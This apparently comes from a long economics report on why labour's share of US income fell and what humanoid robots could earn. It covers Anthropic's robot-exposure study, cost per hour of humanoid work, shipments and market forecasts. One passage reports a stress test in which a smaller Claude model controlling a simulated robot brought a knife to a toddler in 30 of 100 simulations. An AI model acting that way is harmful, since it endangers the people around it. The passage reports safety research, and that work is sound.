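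Simcha Barkai estimated those two markups for the United States in 1984 and 2014. The capital share normally combines payments for the use of machines and buildings with pure profit, which is what remains after a firm has paid for labour and capital. Barkai separated the two. Pure profit's share of income rose by 13.5 percentage points, while the share paid for the use of capital fell by 22%. If he is right, the income that workers lost did not go to pay for machines.

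The weak point is the cost of capital. Most firms own their machines and pay no rent for them, so Barkai had to estimate the cost from returns on corporate debt and shares. Grossman and Oberfield note that this kind of estimate implies that profits were larger before interest rates jumped in the late 1970s than they are today, which does not fit a steady rise in market power. If the accounts miss some investment in software or other intangible assets, the return on it will also look like pure profit.

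Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated an even larger increase, with the average US markup rising from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. If technology had not changed, this would have reduced labour's share by about a quarter, far more than it fell. Karabarbounis believes markups have risen, but not by this much. *Trends in Factor Shares* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2018) gives markups and profits an important role in the half of the global decline that cheaper capital does not explain.

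The cause of the fall also matters for living standards. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, welfare rises substantially if cheaper capital lowers labour's share, but falls modestly if higher markups do.

### Imports and weaker unions

Firms can also reduce what they pay domestic workers by buying from abroad. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin compared US industries between 1993 and 2010 and found that, for each extra percentage point of exposure to imports, the share of an industry's income that went on payroll fell by a further 0.87 points. Raval calculates that the growth of imports could explain about 85% of the fall in the national payroll share over those years.

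The comparison does not prove that imports were the cause. Grossman and Oberfield point out that it does not account for where the imports came from, and that high labour costs in an industry may attract imports. Autor and his colleagues found that labour's share did not fall more in manufacturing industries that faced more competition from China. The movement of work from rich to poor countries also cannot easily explain why labour's share fell in China, India and Mexico too, since they received much of that work.

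When a firm moves work abroad, people still do it, usually for lower pay. A robot maker would have to compete with the foreign wage for that work, so the lost American wages overstate what it could earn from it.

Weaker unions could have reduced labour's share by lowering pay, even if workers kept doing the same work. US union membership fell from about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s to 6% in 2019. Henry Farber and colleagues found that labour's share was higher in US states and years with more union members. The link also held for membership changes that resulted from federal policy in the 1930s and 1940s, which makes local economic conditions a less likely explanation.

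However, Karabarbounis and Neiman observe that labour's share also fell in all the Scandinavian countries, where unions have traditionally been strong. Technology may also have weakened unions, for example by giving skilled workers better opportunities outside them.

The union explanation also depends on the elasticity of substitution. If unions raise wages and firms then decide how many people to employ, labour's share rises only when the elasticity is below one. Above one, firms replace so many workers that total pay falls relative to other income. Weaker unions therefore lower labour's share through wages only if the elasticity is below one. Cheaper capital lowers it only if the elasticity is above one, so the two explanations cannot both work in this way in the same economy.

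Unions can also block new machines, so their decline may have made automation easier and left robots facing less resistance today. But if unions mainly raised wages, their decline has made human workers cheaper and so harder for robots to undercut.

### Housing and depreciation

Matthew Rognlie's work suggests that part of the decline in labour's share has little to do with workers losing income to the owners of businesses. He emphasises the role of rising house prices in capital's growing importance. He also finds that labour's share of US corporate income after depreciation is still within its historical range. The share before depreciation has fallen further, partly because of the shift towards short-lived software and computers.

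Housing cannot explain the recent fall in labour's share in America. Where housing does contribute to a fall, that is not evidence of automation, because higher rents do not mean that machines are doing more work. Depreciation is more relevant to robots, because the money owners spend replacing old machines is revenue for the companies that make the new ones.

### Why the explanations cannot be added up

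Glover and Short attribute 59% of the US decline since 1980 to ageing. They argue that older workers change jobs less often, which lets employers pay them less relative to what they produce. This 59%, the half that Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute to cheaper capital, and the 85% attributed to imports add up to almost twice the total decline, although the three figures cover different places and periods. Grossman and Oberfield estimate that the explanations across the whole literature add up to three or four times the actual decline.

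Researchers can count the same cause several times when they explain the fall in labour's share. For instance, cheaper computers may lead firms to replace workers, help large firms grow and charge higher markups, and make it easier to move work abroad, which weakens unions. Separate studies of automation, markups, offshoring and unions would then each measure part of the effect of cheaper computers.

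Grossman and Oberfield also suspect publication bias. Economists who want to explain a decline look for forces that lower labour's share, and may abandon ideas that turn out to predict a rise. The literature would then describe many forces that lower the share and few that offset them.

A robot maker cannot take one study's percentage as the part of the decline that machines caused. Even a correct estimate for automation could include some of the same decline counted in the estimates for markups and large firms.

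### The decline of 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Grossman and Oberfield thought labour's share was unlikely to keep falling, partly because firms have less reason to invent ways of saving labour when it makes up a smaller part of their spending. So far, the US decline has continued. Between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, employee compensation fell by 1.8 percentage points as a share of US income, about as much as Karabarbounis's preferred whole-economy measure fell per decade between 1996 and 2022.

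The New York Fed's comparison with earlier recessions suggests that the decline since the pandemic may not need a new explanation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in US nonfarm businesses would have had to rise by about 6.2% to keep up with productivity and prices and hold labour's share steady. Pay fell short of that, so the share fell, although the total amount of work did not drop.

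AI could have contributed by raising productivity or by making workers less able to demand higher pay. The timing rules it out as the cause of most of the long decline. Karabarbounis found that in 2022 labour's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. AI has had time to affect the figures for 2025 and 2026, but if it were the main cause in those years, the largest falls should be in industries that use it heavily, such as software and finance. Richard Audoly of the New York Fed instead described a decline across all industries, which is evidence against AI as the main cause but doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

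Humanoid robots are too few to have noticeably reduced labour's share. Even if 100,000 humanoids were working in the United States and each replaced $100,000 of pay a year, the total would be $10 billion, or about 0.06% of the country's wage bill.

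## How much paid work is physical, and how much of it could robots do?

*What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of the tasks Americans do for pay, estimates that physical tasks take up 46% of working time in the United States. It also estimates that existing robots can do about three quarters of this physical work in at least some setting, but are cheaper than people for less than 1% of it. These figures cannot be worked out from labour's share of income.

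### Rating 19,000 tasks

The study covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rated the tasks by the kind of setting in which existing robots can do them. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that the researchers then accounted for how much of each occupation's time a task takes up and how many people work in the occupation. The resulting measure, robot exposure, is the share of working time spent on tasks that existing robots can do in at least some setting.

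| Where existing robots can do the task | Example of such a place | Share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| Only in a setting built for robots | Assembly line | about 23% |
| In a structured workplace that people also use | Warehouse | about 10% |
| In an unstructured place | City street | about 1% |
| Nowhere yet | – | about 12% |
| All physical work | – | 46% |

The first three rows add up to 34% of working time, the study's main result for the share of work robots can do. Two thirds of that work needs a setting built for robots, so an employer might have to rebuild the workplace first. Humanoid makers chose the human shape to avoid this expense. In workplaces designed for people, robots can currently do about 11% of all work, or roughly a quarter of physical work.

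Anthropic also counts robots of every shape. Its definition, autonomous machines that sense and act in the physical world, includes driverless taxis and the low carts that carry shelves around warehouses. Some of the 1% in unstructured places is probably driving, which self-driving cars can do without a humanoid. The share of work that humanoids can do must therefore be smaller than 34%, possibly much smaller. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, write that humanoids have not yet been shown to contribute meaningfully to tasks that involve handling objects.

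Drivers and warehouse workers are highly exposed to robots, but nurses and general repair workers are not, because robots can do little of their work even under tightly controlled conditions. Anthropic estimates that robots and language models together can do tasks that take up about 80% of working time. The remaining 20% depends heavily on personal contact or on physical skills that robots lack.

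### Why 34% shrinks to 0.3%

A robot is cost-competitive at a task if it costs no more than a human worker for the same output. According to *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), Anthropic counted the costs of buying and installing the robot, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. The researchers compared the yearly total with the cost of a person doing the same amount of work. Robots were cost-competitive at tasks that make up 0.3% of working time.

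The condition of equal output can change whether a robot is cheaper than a person. Suppose a restaurant pays a dishwasher $36,000 a year, and a robot that can do the job costs $20,000 a year to own and run. If the robot works half as fast, the restaurant needs two, which cost $40,000 a year, so the person is cheaper. If the cost of robots then falls by 20%, the two cost $32,000 a year and the robots are cheaper.

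최 reports that robots can do 97% of the work in packing jobs, and that Anthropic lists these jobs as ones where robots are already cost-competitive with people. Packing often involves repeating a few motions in one place, so a machine that can make those motions can do most of the job.

Automating only the main task in a job does not save the whole wage, because someone still has to do the other tasks. A robot with a camera can make a weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and check the finished work. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Similarly, restaurants have had dishwashing machines for decades, yet they still pay people to scrape, load, sort and put away the dishes.

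The 0.3% also leaves out most of what robots have already taken over, because the study covers tasks that people still do. Where a robot is clearly cheaper, as in welding car bodies, many employers bought one long ago, so the study doesn't count that work. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of savings that employers have not yet made. It would stay small even during rapid automation if employers bought robots as soon as they became worthwhile.

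### Would it really take 40 years to reach 10%?

Anthropic calculates that robots will be cost-competitive for 10% of tasks in about 40 years if their prices keep falling at the past rate of about 3% a year. Prices would then be roughly 70% lower. A 20% price drop, which would take about seven years at that rate, would raise the cost-competitive share only to 0.8%.

These results also give a rough idea of how expensive robots are today compared with people. The table assumes that a robot's whole yearly cost falls in line with its price and that robots learn no new tasks.

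| Cost of a robot today, relative to a person | Share of all working time |
|---|---|
| The same or less | 0.3% |
| Up to 1.25 times as much | about 0.5% |
| 1.25 to 3.4 times as much | about 9% |
| More than 3.4 times as much | about 24% |

Robots therefore still cost far more than people for most of the work they can do. A small price cut would make little difference, because there are few tasks for which robots cost only slightly more than people. Once prices have fallen by half or more, each further cut could make robots cheaper than people for much more of the work.

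The date depends heavily on how fast costs are assumed to fall. At 5% a year, the same 70% reduction would take 24 years. At 10% it would take 12 years, and at 20% less than six. The date also depends on wages, and 中村 notes that the study's projections hold them constant. If wages rose by 1% a year relative to other prices while robots became 3% cheaper each year, the share would reach 10% after about 30 years.

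There are good reasons to think the past trend is too slow. Engineers programmed most of the robots sold in past decades for one job, and the robot itself was often only part of the expense. Sartor and colleagues point out that deployment and integration are still major barriers compared with the cost of hardware, and that AI could reduce them by letting one robot handle many tasks and surroundings. A robot that learned a new job from spoken instructions could be much cheaper to install, even if its purchase price stayed the same.

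Recent progress makes it more plausible that robots could take over physical work. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models that control robots directly from text and camera images and can cope with unfamiliar places. It also reports that Astra, a general-purpose model, handled objects better than state-of-the-art models built specifically for robots.

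However, the same researchers collected decades of predictions about household and general-purpose robots and found that they have so far been too optimistic. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst thought the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues' own experiments suggest that human supervision could remain a significant cost. They had Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so these are not real-world accident rates. But an employer would not leave a robot with such faults unattended, and the supervisor's wage does not fall by 3% a year. If supervision started at a fifth of a robot's yearly cost and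 never fell, the 70% reduction would take about 70 years instead of 40.

New abilities would probably matter less than cost. Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. The physical work they still cannot do fills about 12% of working time, so another year at that pace would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the share of working time spent on tasks robots could do. After 40 years, that share would be about 41%, compared with 34% today.

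中村 reports that Anthropic also modelled faster progress. The 40-year figure is better read as the result of one price trend than as a prediction of when robots will arrive. Even if robots were cheaper than workers, companies might not adopt them, because customers may prefer people and regulators may restrict the machines. Robots also spread more slowly than software, because a company has to build, install and maintain each one.

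### How much depends on a language model's judgment

According to 中村, Anthropic used Claude to rate what robots can do, analyse jobs, and estimate working times and costs. In some cases the researchers inferred a robot's ability from examples of similar work. Neither the 34% nor the 0.3% was measured in real workplaces.

A separate index by Sartor and colleagues gives a reason to be careful with the 34%. They asked another language model how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, relate to 52 human abilities used at work. They averaged 20 ratings for each pair and checked the results against a survey of people. The model ranked items much as people did, but the size of its scores was wrong, so they recommend using the index only to rank jobs.

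Anthropic's question was more concrete, because Claude had to judge whether existing robots can do a particular task. The resulting exposure levels may therefore be more accurate. Still, the finding that warehouse workers are more exposed than nurses is probably more reliable than the exact 34%, which depends on how generously Claude interpreted "can do".

Robots would still be cost-competitive for very little work if Anthropic's estimates of their costs were somewhat too high. If the estimates were 25% too high, the true cost-competitive share would be about 0.8%, nearly three times the published figure. The estimates would have to be more than three times too high for the true share to be 10% today. Errors of that size are possible for individual tasks, but they would have to be common to change the conclusion.

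The definition of exposure also strongly affects which jobs a study rates as exposed. Sartor and colleagues rank 774 occupations, with pile-driver operators at the top and university teachers of foreign languages at the bottom. Truck drivers and forklift operators are near the top, which agrees with Anthropic. But installation and repair workers as a group score well above average, while Anthropic finds that general repair work is mostly beyond today's robots. The two studies differ here because Sartor and colleagues measure how closely a job matches the capabilities that robotics researchers are working towards, whether or not any robot has them yet. They describe the result as an upper bound on where automation could affect work.

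In both studies, robots and language models affect different people. When Sartor and colleagues compared robot exposure with an existing index of exposure to AI software, the rankings of 22 job families were almost exact opposites. Construction was the family most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI software.

### Why McKinsey and William Blair get smaller numbers

The consultancy McKinsey estimates that robots could do much less. In *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), its research institute calculated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours. Software agents accounted for 44 percentage points of this and robots for 13.

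Nearly all of the gap between McKinsey's 57% and Anthropic's 80% comes from their estimates for robots. Anthropic's total includes 34% that robots can do and 46% that only language models can do, and the second figure is close to McKinsey's 44%. The estimates for robots most likely differ because Anthropic includes tasks that need a purpose-built setting. Without these tasks, its estimate falls from 34% to 11%, slightly below McKinsey's 13%. The two organisations sorted work differently, so the close match could be partly coincidence.

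The investment bank William Blair estimates that physical work accounts for $1.3 to $1.7 trillion of US wages. This is 8 to 10% of the roughly $16.4 trillion a year that US employers now spend on compensation. If physical work's share of pay matched its share of working time, it would come to about $7.5 trillion.

Low pay for physical work cannot explain a difference this large. If William Blair were counting the same hours as Anthropic, an hour of physical work would have to pay between a tenth and a seventh as much as an hour of other work. Benefits, which are included in compensation but not in wages, explain only a small part of the difference. William Blair must therefore be counting much less work than Anthropic.

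William Blair's figure may cover only jobs that are mainly physical. Sartor and colleagues give employment by job family for the occupations they could match across the two indices. Transport, production, construction, repair, cleaning and grounds maintenance, and farming together employ about 34 million people, or 27% of the total. Assuming average pay of $40,000 to $50,000, these workers would earn $1.4 to $1.7 trillion in total, very close to William Blair's range.

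Anthropic's 46% also includes the physical parts of other jobs, such as a nurse turning a patient or a shop assistant filling a shelf. If workers in the six mainly physical families spend 90% of their time on physical tasks, everyone else must spend almost 30% of their time on them to reach Anthropic's total. Robots are much harder to sell for this scattered work, because a hospital cannot save 30% of a nurse's wages unless it reorganises the work so that fewer nurses can do the rest. William Blair's narrower figure may therefore be a better guide to the wages employers could save by replacing whole jobs, and Anthropic's to the amount of physical work in the economy.

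### What is left of $100 of GDP

Labour receives about $60 of every $100 of US GDP, including an estimate for the self-employed. Each later row multiplies that $60 by the share of working time in Anthropic's study.

| Part of GDP | Share of working time | Amount per $100 of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for all work | 100% | about $60 |
| Pay for physical work | 46% | at most $28 |
| Pay for tasks that robots can do in some setting | 34% | at most $20 |
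| Pay for tasks where robots are cost-competitive | 0.3% | about $0.20 |

Adcock's half of GDP would be $50 out of every $100. Existing robots could do work worth at most $20, and only about $7 of that is in workplaces not built for robots. If the cost-competitive share reached 10%, it would be worth about $6. All of these amounts cover robots of every kind, so humanoids would compete for only part of them.

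The $60 starting point is also generous, because US employers now pay only about $50 in compensation. Starting from $50 reduces physical work to $23 and the tasks robots can do to $17.

The two middle amounts are upper limits because they assume that an hour of physical work pays as much as any other hour, when it usually pays less. Anthropic finds that workers exposed to robots earn less than others. Sartor and colleagues find that exposure tends to be lower in better-paid occupations, though the correlation is only moderate (−0.42). There are exceptions, such as airline pilots, who are well paid but rank 14th of the 774 occupations in that study's exposure index.

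The size of the correction depends on the pay gap. The table shows how the $28 and the $20 change at different gaps, assuming that the physical tasks robots can do pay the same as other physical tasks.

| Pay for an hour of physical work, relative to other work | Physical work's share of pay | Pay for physical work | Pay for tasks that robots can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 46% | $28 | $20 |
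| 20% less | 41% | $24 | $18 |
| 40% less | 34% | $20 | $15 |

Lower pay also makes robots harder to sell, because a robot has to cost less than the worker it replaces. The effect on the last step of the chain is less clear. Packers earn relatively little, which would make the true amount smaller than $0.20, but a robot of a given cost can compete more easily where wages are high.

In dollars, 34% of the current US wage bill is about $5.6 trillion a year, and 0.3% is about $50 billion. Most of the difference comes from the price of robots, so the size of the market depends more on how quickly robots become cheaper than on labour's share of GDP.

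## What does an hour of humanoid work cost?

An hour of humanoid work costs what the owner spends on the robot over its life, divided by the hours of human work it replaces. Published estimates run from about $2 to $10. Costs this low depend on the robot being busy for most of the day and working about as fast as a person. Agility Robotics, the first US-listed company that makes only humanoids, quotes a rent that comes to $14 an hour if the robot works 20 hours a day, and $51 if it works a single shift.

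### How to calculate it

cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase + finance + maintenance + energy + supervision) ÷ (hours in the robot's life × utilisation × uptime × relative speed)

A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a person does in an hour. The other terms in the lower half of the formula are:

- Utilisation: the share of the robot's life for which the owner has work for it.
- Uptime: the share of that scheduled time in which the robot is charged and in working order.
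- Relative speed: what the robot gets done in an hour of work, as a fraction of what a person gets done.

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and its owner schedules it for two shifts every weekday, or about 20,000 hours over five years. The purchase price works out to $5 per scheduled hour. But if the robot is available for only 60% of that time, it works 12,000 hours, and at half of human speed it does 6,000 hours' worth of human work. The purchase price alone then comes to about $17 per hour of human-equivalent work.

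The table adds the other costs. In October, Agility gave investors the maintenance figure and the $30.50 an hour for a human worker, including benefits, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). The rest are assumptions for illustration.

| Cost | Over five years | Per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $100,000 | $16.70 |
| Finance at 10% interest | $32,000 | $5.30 |
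| Maintenance and software, $15,000 a year | $75,000 | $12.50 |
| Electricity | $1,000 | $0.20 |
| One supervisor for every ten robots | $61,000 | $10.20 |
| Total | $269,000 | about $45 |

This robot costs almost 50% more than the worker. Halving its price would save about $11 an hour, including interest. Doubling its speed would save about $22 an hour, because every cost in the table would be spread over twice as much work.

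### Where $10, $5 and $2 come from

*This time, we are the horses*, by Seba, Dorr and Libby of the research group RethinkX, gives the example of a robot that costs $200,000 over its lifetime and works 20,000 hours, which comes to $10 an hour. They expect real robots to cost less from the start. They also expect a robot to work perhaps 7,000 hours a year, or 80% of the time, so the one in the example would last under three years.

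The investment bank Macquarie puts the cost at $5.10 an hour. The consultancy Roland Berger thinks humanoids could soon cost about $2 an hour to run, according to The Manila Times' *Humanoid robots are about to move from labs to factory floors* (2026). The article doesn't give the assumptions behind that figure, which may not include the purchase price. For both estimates, the table shows the lifetime cost that would produce the published figure if the robot also worked 20,000 hours.

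| Estimate | Cost per hour | Lifetime cost over 20,000 hours | Cost at half of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RethinkX | $10 | $200,000 | $20 |
| Macquarie | $5.10 | $102,000 | $10.20 |
| Roland Berger | $2 | $40,000 | $4 |

The last column matters because Seba and his co-authors concede that the first humanoids will be slower and less competent than people. They propose tasks per hour per dollar as the right measure, but their $10 figure does not account for speed.

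They predict a cost below $1 an hour before 2035 and below $0.10 before 2045. A robot that draws half a kilowatt uses about 7.5 cents' worth of electricity an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would leave only 2.5 cents of the $0.10 for everything else. That would allow almost no human supervision, since one supervisor at $30.50 an hour would use up the whole hourly budget of 305 robots.

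### What Agility charges

Agility plans to rent out its next robot, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, plus $25,000 for deployment, according to company filings reported by Crowe (2026) in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. The rent covers software and maintenance. The table applies the formula to this rent, without the deployment fee, and shows how fast the robot must work to match a person who costs $30.50 an hour.

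| Hours of work a year | Rent per hour | Speed needed to match a person |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 (20 hours a day, every day) | $14 | 46% |
| 4,000 (two shifts on weekdays) | $25.50 | 84% |
| 2,000 (one shift on weekdays) | $51 | 167% |

Agility uses the first row to argue that Digit is cheaper than a person. Digit 4, the current model, needs an hour of charging for every two hours of work, so it can work at most 16 hours a day, which is too few for that row. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine, which allows about 21 hours a day and is enough. Finding that much work for the robot is harder. 钛媒体 estimates that existing Digits work about 15% of the hours in a year, but it had to guess how many robots each site has.

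Customers can also buy a Digit 5 for about $200,000. Deployment and upkeep bring the total to $400,000 over five years, or $11 an hour if the robot works 20 hours a day.

The robot costs Agility itself much less. The company expects to spend $240,000 on each one over five years: $150,000 on parts, $15,000 on deployment and $75,000 on software and maintenance. That is $6.60 an hour at 20 hours a day. Agility expects parts to fall to $30,000 per robot if it makes 10,000 a year, which would bring the cost down to $3.30 an hour. That is still above Roland Berger's $2, even though it assumes far higher production than today's and nearly constant use, and leaves out research, sales and interest.

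Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker depends on the country. US private employers paid an average of about $46 an hour in mid-2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though that includes office staff. In late 2023, Bangladesh set the minimum wage for garment workers at 12,500 taka a month, then about $113, or roughly 50 cents an hour. A robot that cost $5 an hour would be cheaper than nearly every American worker but about ten times as expensive as a Bangladeshi garment worker on the minimum wage.

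### Who has bought humanoids so far

Chinese companies make almost all of the humanoids that reach customers. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts world shipments at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. AgiBot shipped about 8,400 and Unitree about 5,900.

Other counts are far higher. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report that puts shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 in the same six months. Much of the gap may come from small robots. According to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026), UBTech, another Chinese maker, sold 16,123 humanoids in that half-year, only 921 of them full-size. A similar difference in definition might explain why Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits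 Remain Under Pressure in First Half* gives Unitree's total as 18,000 two-legged humanoids in seven months. Without such a difference, Unitree would have had to ship 12,000 in July alone.

UBTech's full-size robots sold for a total of 590 million yuan, or about $94,000 each, including custom work for the buyers. Agility Robotics told a US Senate committee that a rival Chinese robot was on sale in America for less than $20,000. Spread over 20,000 hours of work, that price would be less than $1 an hour, if the robot lasted that long and had enough work to fill those hours.

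*The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were actually working. Most of the others were for entertainment. TechNode's source classes more than 70% of this year's shipments as industrial or commercial, but "commercial" includes robots that greet shoppers. An HSBC analyst estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand.

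Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTech lost 339 million yuan in the first half. Unitree's revenue comes from selling machines, including four-legged ones, so it is poor evidence that a humanoid's work is worth what the robot costs its owner.

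Agility is closer to selling labour by the hour, and its sales are tiny. It took in $1.8 million in 2025 and $174,362 in the first half of 2026. At the rent Agility quotes for Digit 5, the 2026 figure would pay for between three and four robots. Agility counts nine customer sites, with only a few robots at each. It lists three robots at GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, and eight at the parts maker Schaeffler, though Schaeffler says it has three. Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and has completed several pilots. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was an active customer, Agility replied that it looked forward to working with Amazon again on the next robot.

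Agility also reports more than $300 million in orders, all from one customer, a related party, for 1,000 robots over several years. The orders depend on Digit 5 reaching agreed performance on each task. Agility has built about ten Digit 5s so far and aims for about 800 in 2027. Its factory has room to make 10,000 a year.

The gap between target and delivery is even wider at Tesla. The company has installed most of a production line for a million Optimus robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that it was making several hundred a week in August. Most of the robots stay at Tesla for testing and data collection, and those in its factories do specific programmed tasks under supervision. Elon Musk now expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*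 that Tesla's third-quarter report gives no output, order or revenue figures for Optimus.

Figure AI had built 1,000 of its latest robots by November. Investors valued the company at $39 billion last year, but it is private and has not published its accounts, so its revenue per robot is unknown.

### How fast and how reliable are they?

Apollo, a humanoid from the US company Apptronik, has the best published speed. It reached 96% of the human baseline in warehouse test tasks such as kitting (gathering the parts of an order into a set), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). At that speed, the $45 robot in the worked example would cost about $23 an hour, less than an American warehouse worker. But a robot may be slower over a full shift, with damaged boxes and people in the way, than in these tests. GXO has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, starting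 in late 2027, provided they meet productivity and safety targets.

Nobody has published a working speed for Digit, the humanoid robot with the longest commercial record. At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it moved 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) in about 17 months. 钛媒体 calculates that this is 196 a day for the whole site, about what one person moves in a shift. It then assumes that Digit works at between a fifth and a fifteenth of human speed, which would make it two to seven times as expensive as a person. The total is not enough evidence for so exact a range, because Digit could have worked quickly for only an hour a day. It does show that Digit has replaced very little labour at the site.

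Agility says Digit is about 98% accurate while on task at GXO. If a robot moved 100 totes an hour and a person spent two minutes on each of the two failures, that person's time would cost about $2 per robot per hour, and one worker could look after 15 robots. At 90% accuracy, the cost would rise to $10, and one worker could look after only three robots.

Durability could matter more than either. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk called the hand the main issue and said Tesla still had to make sure that Optimus does not wear out after a month of use. A $20,000 robot that wore out after a month of round-the-clock work would cost about $28 an hour before any other expense.

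GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. This fits Anthropic's finding that robots of all kinds are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of working time. Yet GXO keeps signing agreements, only partly because of the hourly cost. Kelleher told Brady (2026), in *GXO CEO*, that a quarter of warehouse workers leave each year and that he cannot find enough people. An employer who cannot fill a post may have to choose between using a slow robot and leaving the work undone.

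### Working near people

Regulators and standards bodies wrote today's robot safety rules for machines behind fences, according to Roland Berger. A fixed arm can stop immediately when someone comes close, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto that person. Humanoids therefore need new tests, and countries have yet to agree on them.

A fence costs money, takes up floor space and cancels much of the advantage of a robot that fits into human surroundings. Agility calls safe work alongside people "the critical unlock for scaled humanoid adoption", as quoted by The Robot Report. It has designed Digit 5 to work without barriers, and the extra sensors and safety computers partly explain why the parts cost $25,000 more than Digit 4's. Spread over five years at 20 hours a day, the extra $25,000 adds only about 70 cents an hour. Whether regulators and customers will accept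 a robot working without barriers is more uncertain than the added cost.

### Would specialised machines be cheaper?

For most industrial work so far, machines built for one task have been a better choice than humanoids. They need no legs or fingers and are usually faster at that task. Alexander (2026) recounts in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* that the first robot with a real job was a one-armed Unimate, which unloaded hot metal parts at General Motors in 1961. Honda's walking robot ASIMO retired in 2022 without ever having had a real job. 钛媒体 suspects that Amazon has not adopted the humanoid Digit because its warehouses already suit conveyors and wheeled robots, so a humanoid would add little.

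Bain, a consultancy, gives the usual reply that a humanoid needs no expensive refit and can move between many tasks. In terms of the formula, a humanoid should have higher utilisation than a specialised machine, though it works more slowly.

Suppose a warehouse can spend $200,000 on either a sorting machine that is twice as fast as a person or a humanoid that is half as fast as a person. Both are available for two shifts on weekdays over five years. The table ignores upkeep.

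| Work in the warehouse | Sorting machine | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Enough sorting to keep the machine busy 16 hours a day | $5 an hour | $20 an hour |
| Enough sorting for two hours a day, and plenty of other jobs | $40 an hour | $20 an hour |

Specialised machines are therefore better suited to large, steady tasks, and humanoids to a mix of small ones. The humanoid's advantage is still mostly theoretical, because it depends on a robot that can change jobs during the day. At Flowery Branch, Digit lifts totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). That is one repeated job between two specialised machines, and a fixed or wheeled arm might do it too. GXO is also hedging on the robot's shape by trialling humanoids on wheels as well as legs.

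Homes ought to be the best place for a human-shaped robot, since housework is a long list of small jobs and hardly anyone will rebuild a kitchen for a robot. But forecasters have been promising household robots since at least 1983, and have been wrong each time. Even a working one would sit idle for most of the day. If it did housework for two hours a day, it would work 3,650 hours over five years. At a price of $20,000 and half of human speed, it would cost about $11 for each hour of human work it saved, before repairs.

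## How do forecasters turn wages into a market for humanoid robots?

Forecasters estimate the market for humanoid robots in two ways. In the top-down method, they start with the wage bill and assume that a share of it will go to robots. In the bottom-up method, they estimate how many robots customers will buy and multiply by a price. Published totals range from $15 billion to $40 trillion a year, largely because they are for different years and include different kinds of money.

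### Starting from wages

Jonas and Zhong (2025), in *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*, a podcast from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, give the best-known top-down figure:

4 billion workers × $10,000 a year each = $40 trillion a year

This is about a third of world GDP and matches the market size that Figure's founder claims. Both inputs are round numbers, but $10,000 is not too high. If half of the world's $123.6 trillion GDP went to workers, the average worker would earn about $15,000.

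Turning the $40 trillion into a forecast requires an estimate of the share that robots will take over. A 10% share would be work worth $4 trillion a year, and a 30% share would be $12 trillion. Jonas still considers the wage total a more accurate guide to the potential of humanoids than the number of robots times their price. Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) similarly cites labour's share of global GDP, which is over 50%, as a sign of how large the opportunity could be.

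William Blair starts from a narrower set of wages. *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026) ranks US occupations by how repetitive and physical they are, where people do them, how much dexterity they need and how far they depend on human contact. The bank estimates that wages in occupations with meaningful physical exposure total $1.3 to $1.7 trillion a year.

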